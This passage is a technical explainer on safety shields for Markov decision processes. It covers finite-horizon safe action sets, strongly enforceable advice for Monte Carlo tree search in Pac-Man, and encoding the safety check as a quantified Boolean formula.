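# Computing action sets that guarantee safety over a finite horizon with quantified Boolean formulas

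## What are safety shields, decision processes and quantified formulas?

A safety shield is a component that stops a controller from taking unsafe actions. Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical models to prove properties of systems, and researchers now also use them to help learning and planning programs avoid accidents. Before a move, the shield must determine which available actions leave the controller able to stay safe for the next few steps. What happens after each action depends partly on chance, and some actions lead to positions from which no later choice can prevent an accident.

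In the arcade game Pac-Man, Pac-Man eats food pills in a maze while ghosts move through the same corridors, partly at random. He loses if a ghost touches him. A corridor that is empty when he enters can still be a trap, because a ghost may come in at each end. In the 2022 doctoral thesis *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Advice*, Chakraborty asks whether Pac-Man, if he goes north now, can guarantee that he stays safe for the next 8 steps, whatever legal moves the ghosts make. If he can't, a planner can drop "north" and consider only the other moves. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, wrote such questions as logical formulas containing "for all" and "there exists", and used a general-purpose solver to answer them during planning.

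### Decision processes and safety properties

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the controller picks an action and chance picks the next state from a known distribution. The definition that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use has five parts:

- a finite set $S$ of states;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- a function $P$, where $P(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
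- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a terminal reward $R_T(s)$, which scores the state in which a finite run stops.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A state in Pac-Man therefore has to include everything that affects what happens next: the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the remaining pills, and each ghost's last move, since ghosts may not reverse direction. Each step subtracts one point, each pill adds 10, a win adds 500, and a loss subtracts 500. A small grid of 9 by 21 squares has about $10^{16}$ reachable states and the classic 27 by 28 grid has about $10^{23}$, which is too many for a program to visit them all.

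A path $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots s_n$ records one possible run, in which each state after the first can follow from the state and action before it. A strategy maps the path so far to the next action, or to a probability distribution over actions. A strategy is called memoryless if it depends only on the last state of the path.

The support of an action in a given state is the set of next states that have non-zero probability. An absolute safety guarantee depends only on the support, not on the exact probabilities. For example, the Pac-Man experiments of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used "random" ghosts, which choose uniformly among their legal moves, and "directional" ghosts, which head for Pac-Man with probability 0.9 and otherwise move at random. At a crossing where a ghost has three legal moves, a random ghost makes each with probability 1/3. A directional ghost moves towards Pac-Man about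 93% of the time and makes each of the other moves about 3% of the time. The directional ghost is far more dangerous, but both ghosts have the same support, so a guarantee against one also holds against the other.

A safety property states that something bad never happens. In the simplest case, the designer marks some states as unsafe, and a path satisfies the property if it contains no unsafe state. In Pac-Man, the unsafe states are those in which he touches a ghost. Some safety properties also involve time, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that a standard construction handles these too by adding the needed memory to the state, so that a violation is again a visit to an unsafe state.

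### Where shields come from and what they do

Before shields, methods for correcting a program while it runs halted it at the first violation, inserted or suppressed individual actions, or held actions in a buffer until they were known to be harmless. None of these suits a hardware circuit, which has to produce an output at every clock tick. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed a shield, a small extra circuit that reads the inputs and outputs of a complex design and corrects a wrong output immediately.

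Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A real controller may have car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, and may be too complex to verify as a whole. But the critical rules are short: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield for the first two rules needs only a few logic gates. It forces both lights to red for an emergency vehicle, and if both are green it turns the farm road's light red. The third rule also needs memory, because the shield must track which road had green before.

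Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. Correctness means that the combined system always satisfies the critical rules. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the output only when it has to, and then as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could keep both traffic lights red forever, which would be safe but would let nobody cross.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, a problem when some errors are catastrophic. The paper's running example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The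 resulting shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. Unlike a simple alarm, the shield accounts for what could happen next, so it intervenes well before anything has visibly gone wrong.

A shield can act before or after the controller picks an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "preemptive", gives the controller a list of the actions that are safe in the current situation. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes it as a mask over the actions. A post-shield checks the action the controller has picked and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert between the two. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list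 for a pre-shield, but turning a pre-shield into a post-shield requires an extra rule for picking the replacement. A pre-shield is the natural choice for a planner because it removes unsafe actions before the search considers them.

According to Heck and colleagues, classical shields are safe, meaning that a run that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and maximally permissive, meaning that they never interfere with a controller that already satisfies the safety property. But they block every action that could later force a bad state with any positive probability, which may be most actions in a noisy environment. One alternative is to use probabilistic shields, which tolerate a limited risk.

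Both guarantees also hold only relative to the model. If the model leaves out a ghost or treats a collision as harmless, the shield does not protect against that danger. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

After applying shields to reinforcement learning, researchers used them in computer games and, more recently, in robotics and driving. Cano Córdoba tested shields in a driving simulator, where they were meant to prevent collisions with pedestrians and other cars. Shields are related to supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s and covers how a high-level controller can disable certain actions of a lower-level one.

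### Computing a shield beforehand or on the spot

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the whole shield in advance. They treat the environment as an opponent and solve a safety game, a two-player game that the controller wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. The standard algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks them as dangerous, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force the play into a dangerous state, until there are no more to add. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the controller can avoid unsafe states forever, and the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the play inside it. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph, so the water tank game, with 602 states, is easy to solve.

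Even a linear-time algorithm is impractical when the graph has $10^{23}$ states. A designer can shrink the model by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the food pills in Pac-Man. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, computed the risk of each decision beforehand and stored the resulting shield as a lookup table. In their experiments, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of moving parts in the model.

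The alternative is to compute the answer only where the program needs it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did so for a two-player version of the game Snake. While the snake travels towards its next decision point, their shield works out which situations may hold on arrival and how risky each action would be there over the next $k$ steps. This avoids both the long computation in advance and the huge table, and it copes with environments that change. It has costs of its own:

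- The method has no worst-case computation time, so the answer may arrive too late unless the controller can wait.
- If every state calls for a decision, there is almost no time between decisions to compute anything.
- With a fixed number of steps, the controller may still walk into a situation where every action is bad, just beyond the range of the check.

Könighofer and colleagues also found that, in most of their experiments, policies learned under a shield were less safe than policies learned without one. The shielded learners never had to learn what was dangerous, so they still need the shield after training.

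Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used a limited lookahead of this kind for Atari games. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, found that the best available learned players violated most of them, and improved safety by exploring a bounded number of future states. Their method enumerates states one by one. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also look a limited number of steps ahead from the current state, but they describe the future in a formula and use a solver for the case analysis. They note that their framework could also use a precomputed shield when one is available.

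### Receding-horizon planning and Monte Carlo tree search

A shield says which moves are acceptable, and something else has to choose among them. In receding-horizon planning the controller fixes a number of steps $H$, the search horizon, and looks for the first action of a plan that is good over the next $H$ steps. It plays that one action, chance produces a new state, and the controller plans again from there. Process engineers have used the approach since the 1980s. The plan aims at a high expected total reward, where the total for one path is

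$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t) + R_T(s_H).$$

The terminal reward compensates for ignoring rewards beyond the horizon $H$. In Pac-Man, it is higher when pills are near and ghosts are far away. For a large class of MDPs, an exact planner of this kind gets arbitrarily close to the best long-run average reward if $H$ is large enough.

Exact planning soon becomes impossible. Suppose Pac-Man has four moves at each step and the ghosts have sixteen possible joint replies. Ten steps then give $64^{10}$ paths, about $10^{18}$. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeatedly samples a small number of these paths to grow a search tree from the current state, concentrating on the actions that have done well so far. It is one of the main components of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Each node stands for a path from the current state, and MCTS stores an average reward and a visit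 count for each node and for each action available there. One iteration has three phases.

**Selection.** The program starts at the root and walks down the existing tree. At each node it chooses an action by a fixed rule and draws the next state at random from the MDP. The usual rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), published in 2006. At node $p$ it picks the action $a$ that maximises

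$$\mathsf{value}(p,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathsf{count}(p)}{\mathsf{count}(p,a)}}.$$

The left-hand term is the action's average reward so far, and the square root is a bonus for actions the search has seldom tried. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. For example, suppose a node has 100 visits and $C=1$. Action A averages 0.6 over 80 visits, and action B averages 0.5 over 20. Their scores are about 0.84 and 0.98, so the program tries B next even though A has the higher average. B's bonus shrinks as its visits add up.

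**Simulation.** The walk eventually leaves the tree. The program adds the new node and needs a first estimate of its value, so it plays out one or more continuations up to the horizon, usually with random actions, and averages their rewards. The estimate is crude. (If the walk reaches depth $H$ while still inside the tree, the program uses the terminal reward and skips this phase.)

In the **backpropagation** step, the program goes back over the nodes it passed through. At each node, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average with the rewards collected from that node onwards plus the new estimate. When it runs out of time or iterations, the program plays the action with the best average at the root.

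Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that this procedure converges whatever method supplies the first estimates. After $n$ iterations, the expected value at the root differs from the true optimum over $H$ steps by at most a constant times $(\ln n)/n$, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action tends to zero. These results describe the long run, and a short search can still miss rare outcomes. A directional ghost takes an unlikely turn about once in 30 times, so twenty samples will miss that turn about half the time. If that turn kills Pac-Man, a short search may rate the move leading there as excellent, whereas a check that covers the whole support always includes the turn.

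### From satisfiability to quantified formulas

Such a check needs a language. A propositional formula combines variables that are either true or false with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\neg$). The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Take

$$(a \lor x) \land (\neg a \lor \neg x).$$

The left-hand bracket requires at least one of $a$ and $x$ to be true, and the right-hand bracket requires at least one to be false. The formula is satisfiable, and its satisfying assignments are exactly those in which $a$ and $x$ differ.

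SAT treats all variables alike, as if one person could set every one of them. That is enough for finding a single path on which Pac-Man survives, but on such a path the ghosts may simply have been kind. A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) removes this freedom by putting "for all" ($\forall$) or "there exists" ($\exists$) in front of each variable. Peyrer and Pulina (2026), in *The QBF Gallery 2026*, a report on the latest comparison of QBF solvers, give this example:

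$$\forall a\, \exists x : (a \lor x) \land (\neg a \lor \neg x).$$

It is true. Whatever value $a$ takes, $x$ can take the opposite one. Now swap the quantifiers:

$$\exists x\, \forall a : (a \lor x) \land (\neg a \lor \neg x).$$

This is false because a single value of $x$ now has to work for both values of $a$. If $x$ is true, the formula fails when $a$ is true, and if $x$ is false, it fails when $a$ is false. The order of the quantifiers determines which choice can depend on the other. For example, suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with two exits, and a ghost is about to enter through one of them. Let $a$ be true if the ghost enters on the left, and $x$ be true if Pac-Man leaves on the left. Pac-Man can escape if he sees where the ghost enters before he chooses an exit, but if he has to choose first, neither exit is guaranteed to be safe.

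Most solvers take formulas in prenex conjunctive normal form, also called prenex clause form. A formula in this form starts with all its quantifiers, called the prefix, followed by clauses joined by "and", called the matrix. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The example above has this form.

Neighbouring variables in the prefix with the same quantifier form a quantifier block, and each switch between "for all" and "there exists" is a quantifier alternation. The prefix $\forall a_1 \forall a_2 \exists x_1 \exists x_2 \forall b$ has three blocks and two alternations. Reordering variables within a block never changes the truth of the formula, but moving a variable to another block can, as the swap showed. A SAT problem is the special case with a single "there exists" block.

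Deciding a QBF is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The number of quantifier alternations varies widely between applications and has little to do with the size of the formula. In the benchmarks of Peyrer and Pulina, formulas that compare product configurations have about 428,000 variables on average but only one alternation. Formulas for Connect Four from an empty board have about 2,000 variables and between 10 and 24 alternations, because each round of play adds one quantifier block for the opponent's move and another for the reply.

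## Which actions guarantee safety for a fixed number of steps?

Even a small risk at every decision makes an accident almost certain over a long enough run. Könighofer and colleagues note that the probability of violating a safety property over an infinite horizon is often one, and that modelling errors may add up over time. They therefore judge safety only over the next few steps. Over that horizon, there are often actions that carry no risk, provided the controller chooses its later actions well.

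### The condition for a single action

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, and write $\mathsf{Supp}(s,a)$ for the support of action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the controller is in a state $s_0$ outside $U$. Action $a_0$ is safe for $h$ steps if

$$\forall s_1\,\exists a_1\,\forall s_2\,\exists a_2\cdots\exists a_{h-1}\,\forall s_h:\quad s_1,\dots,s_h\notin U.$$

Each $a_t$ ranges over all actions, and each $s_t$ ranges over $\mathsf{Supp}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, the states that can follow the previous state and action. The safe action set $\mathsf{Act}_h(s_0)$ contains every action $a_0$ that meets this condition. The set is empty in an unsafe state. The slides *Monte Carlo Tree Search for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) give the condition in this form for the first action of a plan.

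For $h=1$, the condition contains no "there exists" and only rules out actions that could lead directly to an unsafe state. For $h=3$, a first move in Pac-Man meets the condition if, wherever the ghosts go next, Pac-Man has a second move such that, wherever they go after that, he has a third move after which no ghost can touch him.

The order of the quantifiers reflects which states the controller has observed when it chooses each action. It observes $s_1$ before choosing $a_1$, so $a_1$ may depend on $s_1$, and $a_2$ may depend on $s_1$ and $s_2$. If the formula is true, these choices form a strategy that keeps the controller safe for $h$ steps after $a_0$.

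A model with five states is enough to show how this works. State X is unsafe, and the controller has two actions, l and r:

| State | Action l leads to | Action r leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C (0.9) or D (0.1) |
| B | A | X |
| C | A | C |
| D | X (0.01) or A (0.99) | X (0.5) or C (0.5) |

From A, neither action can reach X in one step, so the safe action set for $h=1$ is {l, r}. For $h=2$, action l is still safe, because the controller can play l again at B and return to A. Action r isn't safe, because it may lead to D, where both actions can reach X. The set therefore shrinks to {l} and stays {l} for every larger $h$, since the controller can go back and forth between A and B indefinitely. At D the set is empty for every $h$.

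### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The same sets come out of a simple recursion. Let $W_0$ be all states outside $U$. For $h\geq 1$ and $s\notin U$, define

$$\mathsf{Act}_h(s)=\{a : \mathsf{Supp}(s,a)\subseteq W_{h-1}\},\qquad W_h=\{s\notin U : \mathsf{Act}_h(s)\neq\emptyset\}.$$

$W_h$ contains the states from which the controller can guarantee safety for $h$ steps. An action is safe for $h$ steps if all its possible outcomes lie in $W_{h-1}$.

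This recursion matches the alternating formula. The part after $\forall s_1$, which is $\exists a_1\forall s_2\cdots\forall s_h$, holds exactly when some action at $s_1$ is safe for $h-1$ steps. Together with $s_1\notin U$, this means $s_1\in W_{h-1}$. The whole formula therefore holds exactly when every $s_1$ in the support of $a_0$ belongs to $W_{h-1}$. The same argument applies at each later step, down to $W_0$.

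In the example, $W_0$ is {A, B, C, D}. D is removed in the first round because both of its actions may lead to X, which leaves $W_1$ = {A, B, C}. In the second round, A loses action r because r may lead to D, but it keeps l. B and C each still have a safe action, so $W_2$ equals $W_1$ and the set doesn't change after that.

The recursion also shows that the controller's safe actions depend only on the current state and the number of steps left, so the controller doesn't need to store how it reached that state.

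Suppose we treat chance as the opponent in a safety game and let it pick any outcome in the support. The opponent can then force a visit to $U$ within $h$ steps from exactly the states outside $W_h$. In game theory, these states are called the opponent's attractor to $U$, cut off after $h$ rounds. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) uses the full attractor, without the cut-off, to find the winning region.

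Attractors are often indexed by the number of single moves. For example, an exercise sheet from LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, defines the $k$-th set as the positions from which a player can reach the target in at most $k$ moves. One step of an MDP consists of two moves, the controller's action and the environment's response, so the states outside $W_h$ are the controller's positions in the attractor for $2h$ moves.

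Negating the alternating formula leads to the same picture. If $a_0$ is not safe for $h$ steps, then

$$\exists s_1\,\forall a_1\,\exists s_2\cdots\forall a_{h-1}\,\exists s_h:\quad \text{some } s_t\in U.$$

This is a plan for the opponent. After r at A, the opponent picks D and then picks X whatever the controller plays. Lecture notes from the German research centre CISPA call a game "determined" if every position is winning for one of the two players. The negation shows that the $h$-step safety game is determined, since either the controller has a plan that always avoids $U$ or the opponent has one that always reaches it.

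### Why the probabilities drop out

Neither the formula nor the recursion contains a probability. In the example, r leads to D with probability 0.1, but r would be unsafe for two steps at any probability above zero.

A strategy is safe for $h$ steps with probability one if and only if it is safe on every possible path of that length. If some possible path reaches an unsafe state within $h$ steps, the probability of that path is a product of finitely many positive numbers. It is therefore positive, and the strategy's probability of staying safe is below one. If no such path exists, the probability of staying safe is exactly one. Safety on every possible path is also what a strategy needs to beat an opponent who picks the outcomes.

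The controller can't get arbitrarily close to certainty either. If $q$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model, then every violating path of at most $h$ steps has probability at least $q^h$ under a strategy that doesn't randomise. Choosing randomly among such strategies does no better than the best of them. For example, if the controller plays r at A, its best option over two steps is to play l if it lands in D. It then reaches X with probability $0.1\times 0.01=0.001$. The chance of safety after r is therefore at most 99.9%, so the safe action set for $h=2$ excludes r.

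The equivalence also holds without a time limit. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that, for safety in MDPs, winning on every path ("sure" winning) is equivalent to winning with probability one ("almost-sure" winning) and to winning with probability as close to one as desired ("limit-sure" winning). Sure and almost-sure winning coincide because a run that violates a safety property does so after a finite number of steps, and any finite stretch of a possible run has positive probability (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, 2025).

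For other goals, winning with probability one can differ from winning in every possible run. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a deck from which one card is missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes, and wins by naming the missing card. If she waits until she has seen all the other 51 cards, she wins with probability one. But there is a possible infinite run in which one of those cards never comes up, so she never guesses and loses. An opponent who controlled the shuffling could force such a run, while chance produces one with probability zero. This difference can't arise with safety, because a safety violation always occurs after finitely many steps.

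In the game, the controller commits to an action before the opponent picks the outcome. An absolute guarantee must cover the worst outcome even though real ghosts move at random rather than to do the most harm, because random moves will sometimes produce that outcome.

The same reasoning is useful when the designer isn't sure of the model. Candidate models with the same supports, like those of the random and directional ghosts, have the same safe action sets. If the supports differ, the designer can take their union, which counts an outcome as possible if any candidate allows it. An action that is safe in this combined model is safe in each candidate. But the union can be too strict, because after a transition that only some candidates allow, the controller can rule out the others and has fewer possibilities to guard against. Chatterjee and colleagues account for this by solving the problem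 separately for each set of candidates that may remain. The resulting decision problem is PSPACE-complete in general but takes polynomial time for a fixed number of candidates.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Replacing every "for all" in the safety condition with "there exists" gives a formula that no longer expresses safety. It reduces the question to satisfiability, checking only whether some path starts with the given action and avoids unsafe states. At A, action r passes this test for two steps because the path from A to C and back to A is safe. The path through D also passes, since the controller may play l there and happen to reach a safe state.

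Counting the paths that avoid X favors r. Of the eight two-step paths from A, five avoid X, and four of those start with r. Random play is equally misleading. If the controller plays l at A and then chooses its next action by tossing a coin, it reaches X half the time, because r at B leads straight there. If it plays r at A and then tosses a coin, it reaches X only about 2.6% of the time. A planner that estimated danger from random continuations would rate l about twenty times as dangerous as r, even though l is the only action at A that guarantees safety for two steps.

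A different mistake is to fix $a_1$ before seeing $s_1$, which moves $\exists a_1$ in front of $\forall s_1$. The result is sound but too strict, because one reply has to work for every outcome. In the model above, both orders give the same answer, since l has only one outcome and r fails either way. They differ if, at C, l leads to A and r leads to X, while at D, l leads to X and r leads to C. Then r at A is safe for two steps, because the controller can play l at C and r at D. But the stricter formula excludes r, because no single reply is safe at both C and D.

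Finally, one could demand safety whatever the controller does later, with "for all" in front of its future actions as well. That rejects even l at A, on the grounds that the controller might foolishly play r at B. The table compares the four tests for $h=2$:

| Test for the first action at A | l | r | r in the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exists s_1\exists a_1\exists s_2$: a lucky path exists | passes | passes | passes |
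| $\forall s_1\exists a_1\forall s_2$: the safety condition | passes | fails | passes |
| $\exists a_1\forall s_1\forall s_2$: one reply fixed in advance | passes | fails | fails |
| $\forall s_1\forall a_1\forall s_2$: any later play | fails | fails | fails |

An action that passes one of these tests also passes all the tests above it in the table.

### Looking further ahead can only remove actions

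A strategy that keeps the controller safe for $h+1$ steps also keeps it safe for the first $h$ of them. It follows that

$$\mathsf{Act}_{h+1}(s)\subseteq\mathsf{Act}_h(s)\quad\text{and}\quad W_{h+1}\subseteq W_h.$$

The recursion gives the same result by induction. By definition, $W_1\subseteq W_0$. If $W_h\subseteq W_{h-1}$, then an action whose outcomes all lie in $W_h$ also has all its outcomes in $W_{h-1}$, so $\mathsf{Act}_{h+1}(s)\subseteq\mathsf{Act}_h(s)$ for every state $s$. A state with an action in the smaller set also has one in the larger set, so $W_{h+1}\subseteq W_h$.

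A short lookahead therefore never rejects an action that a longer lookahead would accept, but it may accept an action that leads into a trap. A controller at A that checks only one step ahead may choose r. If it lands in D, the next check returns the empty set, and the controller can no longer guarantee safety.

The sets must eventually stop shrinking because there are only finitely many states to remove. Once $W_h=W_{h-1}$, the next round of the recursion repeats the last one, so all later sets are the same. This happens at $h=2$ in the example, but it can happen earlier. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues point out that Pac-Man always has a safe move if there is only one ghost and the maze has no deadlocks. Then $W_1=W_0$, so checking one step ahead is enough for any horizon.

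### Advice that a controller can enforce

The condition so far concerns a single decision, but a planner searches whole trees of decisions, so Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use a more general notion. A symbolic advice $\psi$ is a logical formula that is true or false of a finite path. It can express a safety property, such as "Pac-Man never touches a ghost", or require the path to reach a goal or match a regular expression. The advice selects the paths of length $H$ that make it true.

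A set of good paths is not yet something the controller can act on, since it doesn't choose the outcomes. This is where strong enforceability comes in. A nondeterministic strategy maps each path to a set of permitted actions instead of a single action. A path follows the strategy if every action on it was permitted at the time, whatever outcomes came up. The advice $\psi$ is strongly enforceable from $s_0$ for horizon $H$ if there is a nondeterministic strategy $\sigma$ with two properties:

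- the paths of length $H$ from $s_0$ that follow $\sigma$ are exactly those that satisfy $\psi$;
- $\sigma$ permits at least one action after every shorter path that follows it.

Chakraborty calls this simply "enforceable" advice.

The advice "avoid X" is not strongly enforceable from A for $H=2$. The path A, r, D, l, A satisfies it, so $\sigma$ would have to permit l after the controller reaches D. But then $\sigma$ also allows the path A, r, D, l, X, which violates the advice. In an example from Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, Pac-Man goes left and the red ghost happens to go up. This path is safe, but no safe strategy for Pac-Man includes it, because he might have lost by going left.

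After any path and action, strongly enforceable advice allows either every possible outcome or none. Suppose it allows the outcome $s'$ after path $p$ and action $a$, meaning that some continuation from there satisfies the advice. Then $p$ follows $\sigma$ and $\sigma$ permits $a$, so any other outcome $s''$ of $a$ also gives a path that follows $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ never runs out of actions, that path can continue under $\sigma$ to length $H$. The completed path satisfies the advice, so the advice allows $s''$ too.

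Without this property, filtering paths would distort the model. If a planner deleted all paths through X and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, then at D, action l would lead to A with probability 1 instead of 0.99, and r would lead to C with probability 1 instead of 0.5. D, the most dangerous state in the model, would therefore look perfectly safe. Strongly enforceable advice removes actions without changing the outcomes of the remaining actions or their probabilities. The convergence proof for tree search relies partly on this.

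### The greatest enforceable part

If $\psi$ isn't strongly enforceable, the controller can still enforce part of it. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues extract the largest strongly enforceable advice $\varphi$ whose paths all satisfy $\psi$. It isn't obvious that a single largest one exists, because there might have been two incompatible ways to stay safe, neither containing the other.

A largest strongly enforceable part exists because the union of two strongly enforceable parts is again strongly enforceable. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be strategies that enforce two such parts. The combined strategy permits the actions of $\sigma_1$ after a path that follows $\sigma_1$, the actions of $\sigma_2$ after a path that follows $\sigma_2$, and the actions of both after a path that follows both. The controller can switch from one strategy to the other only while its path so far follows both. Its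 path therefore always follows at least one of them from the start, so the combined strategy never runs out of actions. The paths of length $H$ that follow the combined strategy are exactly those in the union of the two parts. Since there are only finitely many paths of length $H$, the union of all strongly enforceable parts is also strongly enforceable, and it is the largest.

The intersection of two enforceable ways to avoid X may not be enforceable. At C, "always play l" and "always play r" are both enforceable and avoid X, but no path satisfies both.

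If no part of $\psi$ is strongly enforceable, there is nothing to extract. The empty set of paths doesn't count as a strongly enforceable part, because the strategy must permit at least one action at the start. This happens at D, where "avoid X" can't be enforced for any horizon.

For safety properties, Chakraborty derives the greatest part from a known theorem that every safety game has a most general winning strategy, which is nondeterministic and includes all the others. He applies the theorem to the tree of all paths of length up to $H$. Without a time limit, goals such as "eventually reach A" have no most general strategy. The controller could stay at C for any finite number of steps before leaving and still succeed, but a strategy that permits all of these plans also permits staying at C forever. A fixed horizon removes this problem, so the union argument works for every kind of advice.

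In the example, the greatest enforceable part can be much smaller than the set of safe paths. For $H=2$, five paths from A avoid X, but the greatest enforceable part contains only the one that goes from A to B and back by playing l twice. For $H=3$, it contains three of the thirteen safe paths.

### Testing one action at one node

At a given node of its search tree, a planner needs only the actions that the greatest enforceable part permits there, so it doesn't have to write out that part in full. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show in their Lemma 23 that the alternating formula can be used to check whether an action is permitted, one action at a time.

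Let $\varphi$ be the greatest strongly enforceable part of $\psi$ from $s_0$ for horizon $H$, and let $\sigma_\varphi(p)$ be the set of actions it permits after path $p$. Take a path $p$ that follows $\sigma_\varphi$ and has length $|p|<H$, so that $k=H-|p|$ steps remain. Then $a_0\in\sigma_\varphi(p)$ if and only if

$$\forall s_1\,\exists a_1\,\forall s_2\cdots\exists a_{k-1}\,\forall s_k:\quad p\cdot a_0s_1a_1s_2\dots s_k\models\psi,$$

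where the symbol $\models$ means that the path on its left satisfies the advice on its right.

**Permitted actions pass the test.** The proof is by induction on $k$. If $k=1$ and $\sigma_\varphi$ permits $a_0$ after $p$, then for every outcome $s_1$ the path $p\cdot a_0s_1$ has length $H$ and follows $\sigma_\varphi$, so it satisfies $\varphi$ and therefore $\psi$.

Now let $k>1$ and assume the claim for $k-1$. Take any outcome $s_1$ of $a_0$. The path $p\cdot a_0s_1$ follows $\sigma_\varphi$ and has $k-1$ steps left. Since $\sigma_\varphi$ never runs out of actions, it permits some $a_1$ after this path. By the induction hypothesis, $a_1$ passes the test for $k-1$ steps, meaning that $\forall s_2\exists a_2\cdots\forall s_k$ holds after $p\cdot a_0s_1a_1$. Since $s_1$ was arbitrary, $a_0$ passes the test for $k$ steps.

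**Actions that pass the test are permitted.** Suppose $a_0$ passes but $\sigma_\varphi$ doesn't permit it after $p$. Since the formula is true, there is a reply $a_1$ to every $s_1$, a reply $a_2$ to every $s_2$ after that, and so on. We extend $\sigma_\varphi$ by also permitting $a_0$ after $p$ and then playing these replies. The added choices can't conflict with the old ones, because no path through $p\cdot a_0$ follows $\sigma_\varphi$. The extended strategy never runs out of actions, and all its paths of length $H$ satisfy $\psi$. Its paths therefore form a strongly enforceable part of $\psi$ that is larger than $\varphi$, which contradicts $\varphi$ being the greatest such part.

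Busatto-Gaston and colleagues originally stated the formula for a node at "depth $i$" and ended it with $s_{H-i+1}$, and Chakraborty repeats this in his thesis. The indexing gives the right number of steps only if the root of the tree has depth one. Elsewhere in their paper, the depth of a node is the length of its path, so the root has depth zero and the formula would extend every path to $H+1$ steps, one too many. Writing $k=H-|p|$ avoids the problem.

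For a safety property, $\sigma_\varphi(p)$ equals the set $\mathsf{Act}_k(s)$ from the backward recursion, where $s$ is the last state of $p$, because the path up to that node is already safe. In the example with $H=3$, the controller starts at A with three steps left, and only l is permitted. After l leads to B, again only l is permitted. When the controller is back at A with one step left, both l and r are permitted, because visiting D in the last step does no harm within the horizon. A planner that replans from scratch after every real move doesn't act on this larger set, because it always has the full three steps left in its current state.

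Busatto-Gaston and colleagues argue for computing the permitted actions on the fly in this way because a direct encoding of the whole enforceable advice may be impractically large. The formula for a single action still gains another "for all" with each extra step. In practice, they suggest replacing $k$ with a smaller lookahead depth $h$, which limits the guarantee to the next $h$ steps.

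## How is the safety question written as a quantified Boolean formula?

QBF solvers work only with true-or-false variables. To check with a solver whether an action is safe for $h$ steps, a programmer has to encode states, actions and outcomes as bits and the rules of the environment as clauses. The condition "for every next state in the support" is the easiest part to get wrong, because a solver's "for all" covers every combination of bits, including those that no legal move can produce.

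### States, actions and chance as bits

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use Boolean variables for the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts at each future step. Chakraborty groups the variables into one set of state variables for each time from 0 to $H$ and one set of action variables for each time from 0 to $H-1$. The small grid has 189 squares, so each position takes 8 bits, and the positions of Pac-Man and four ghosts take 40 bits per time step. Each ghost needs another 2 bits for its last move, since it may not reverse direction. Pac-Man's action takes 2 bits.

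The five-state example from the previous section is small enough to encode by hand. Three bits describe the state at time $t$. The bit $x_t$ is true only in the unsafe state X, and $b_t$ and $c_t$ tell the other four apart:

| State | $x_t$ | $b_t$ | $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One more bit, $a_t$, is false for action l and true for action r.

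The safety condition begins with "for all $s_1$ in the support", and a direct translation makes the three bits of $s_1$ universal. The formula then covers all eight combinations of those bits, although only two of them, the codes for C and D, can occur after r at A. The other six break the transition rules, so a formula that simply requires $s_1$ to follow those rules is false for every action.

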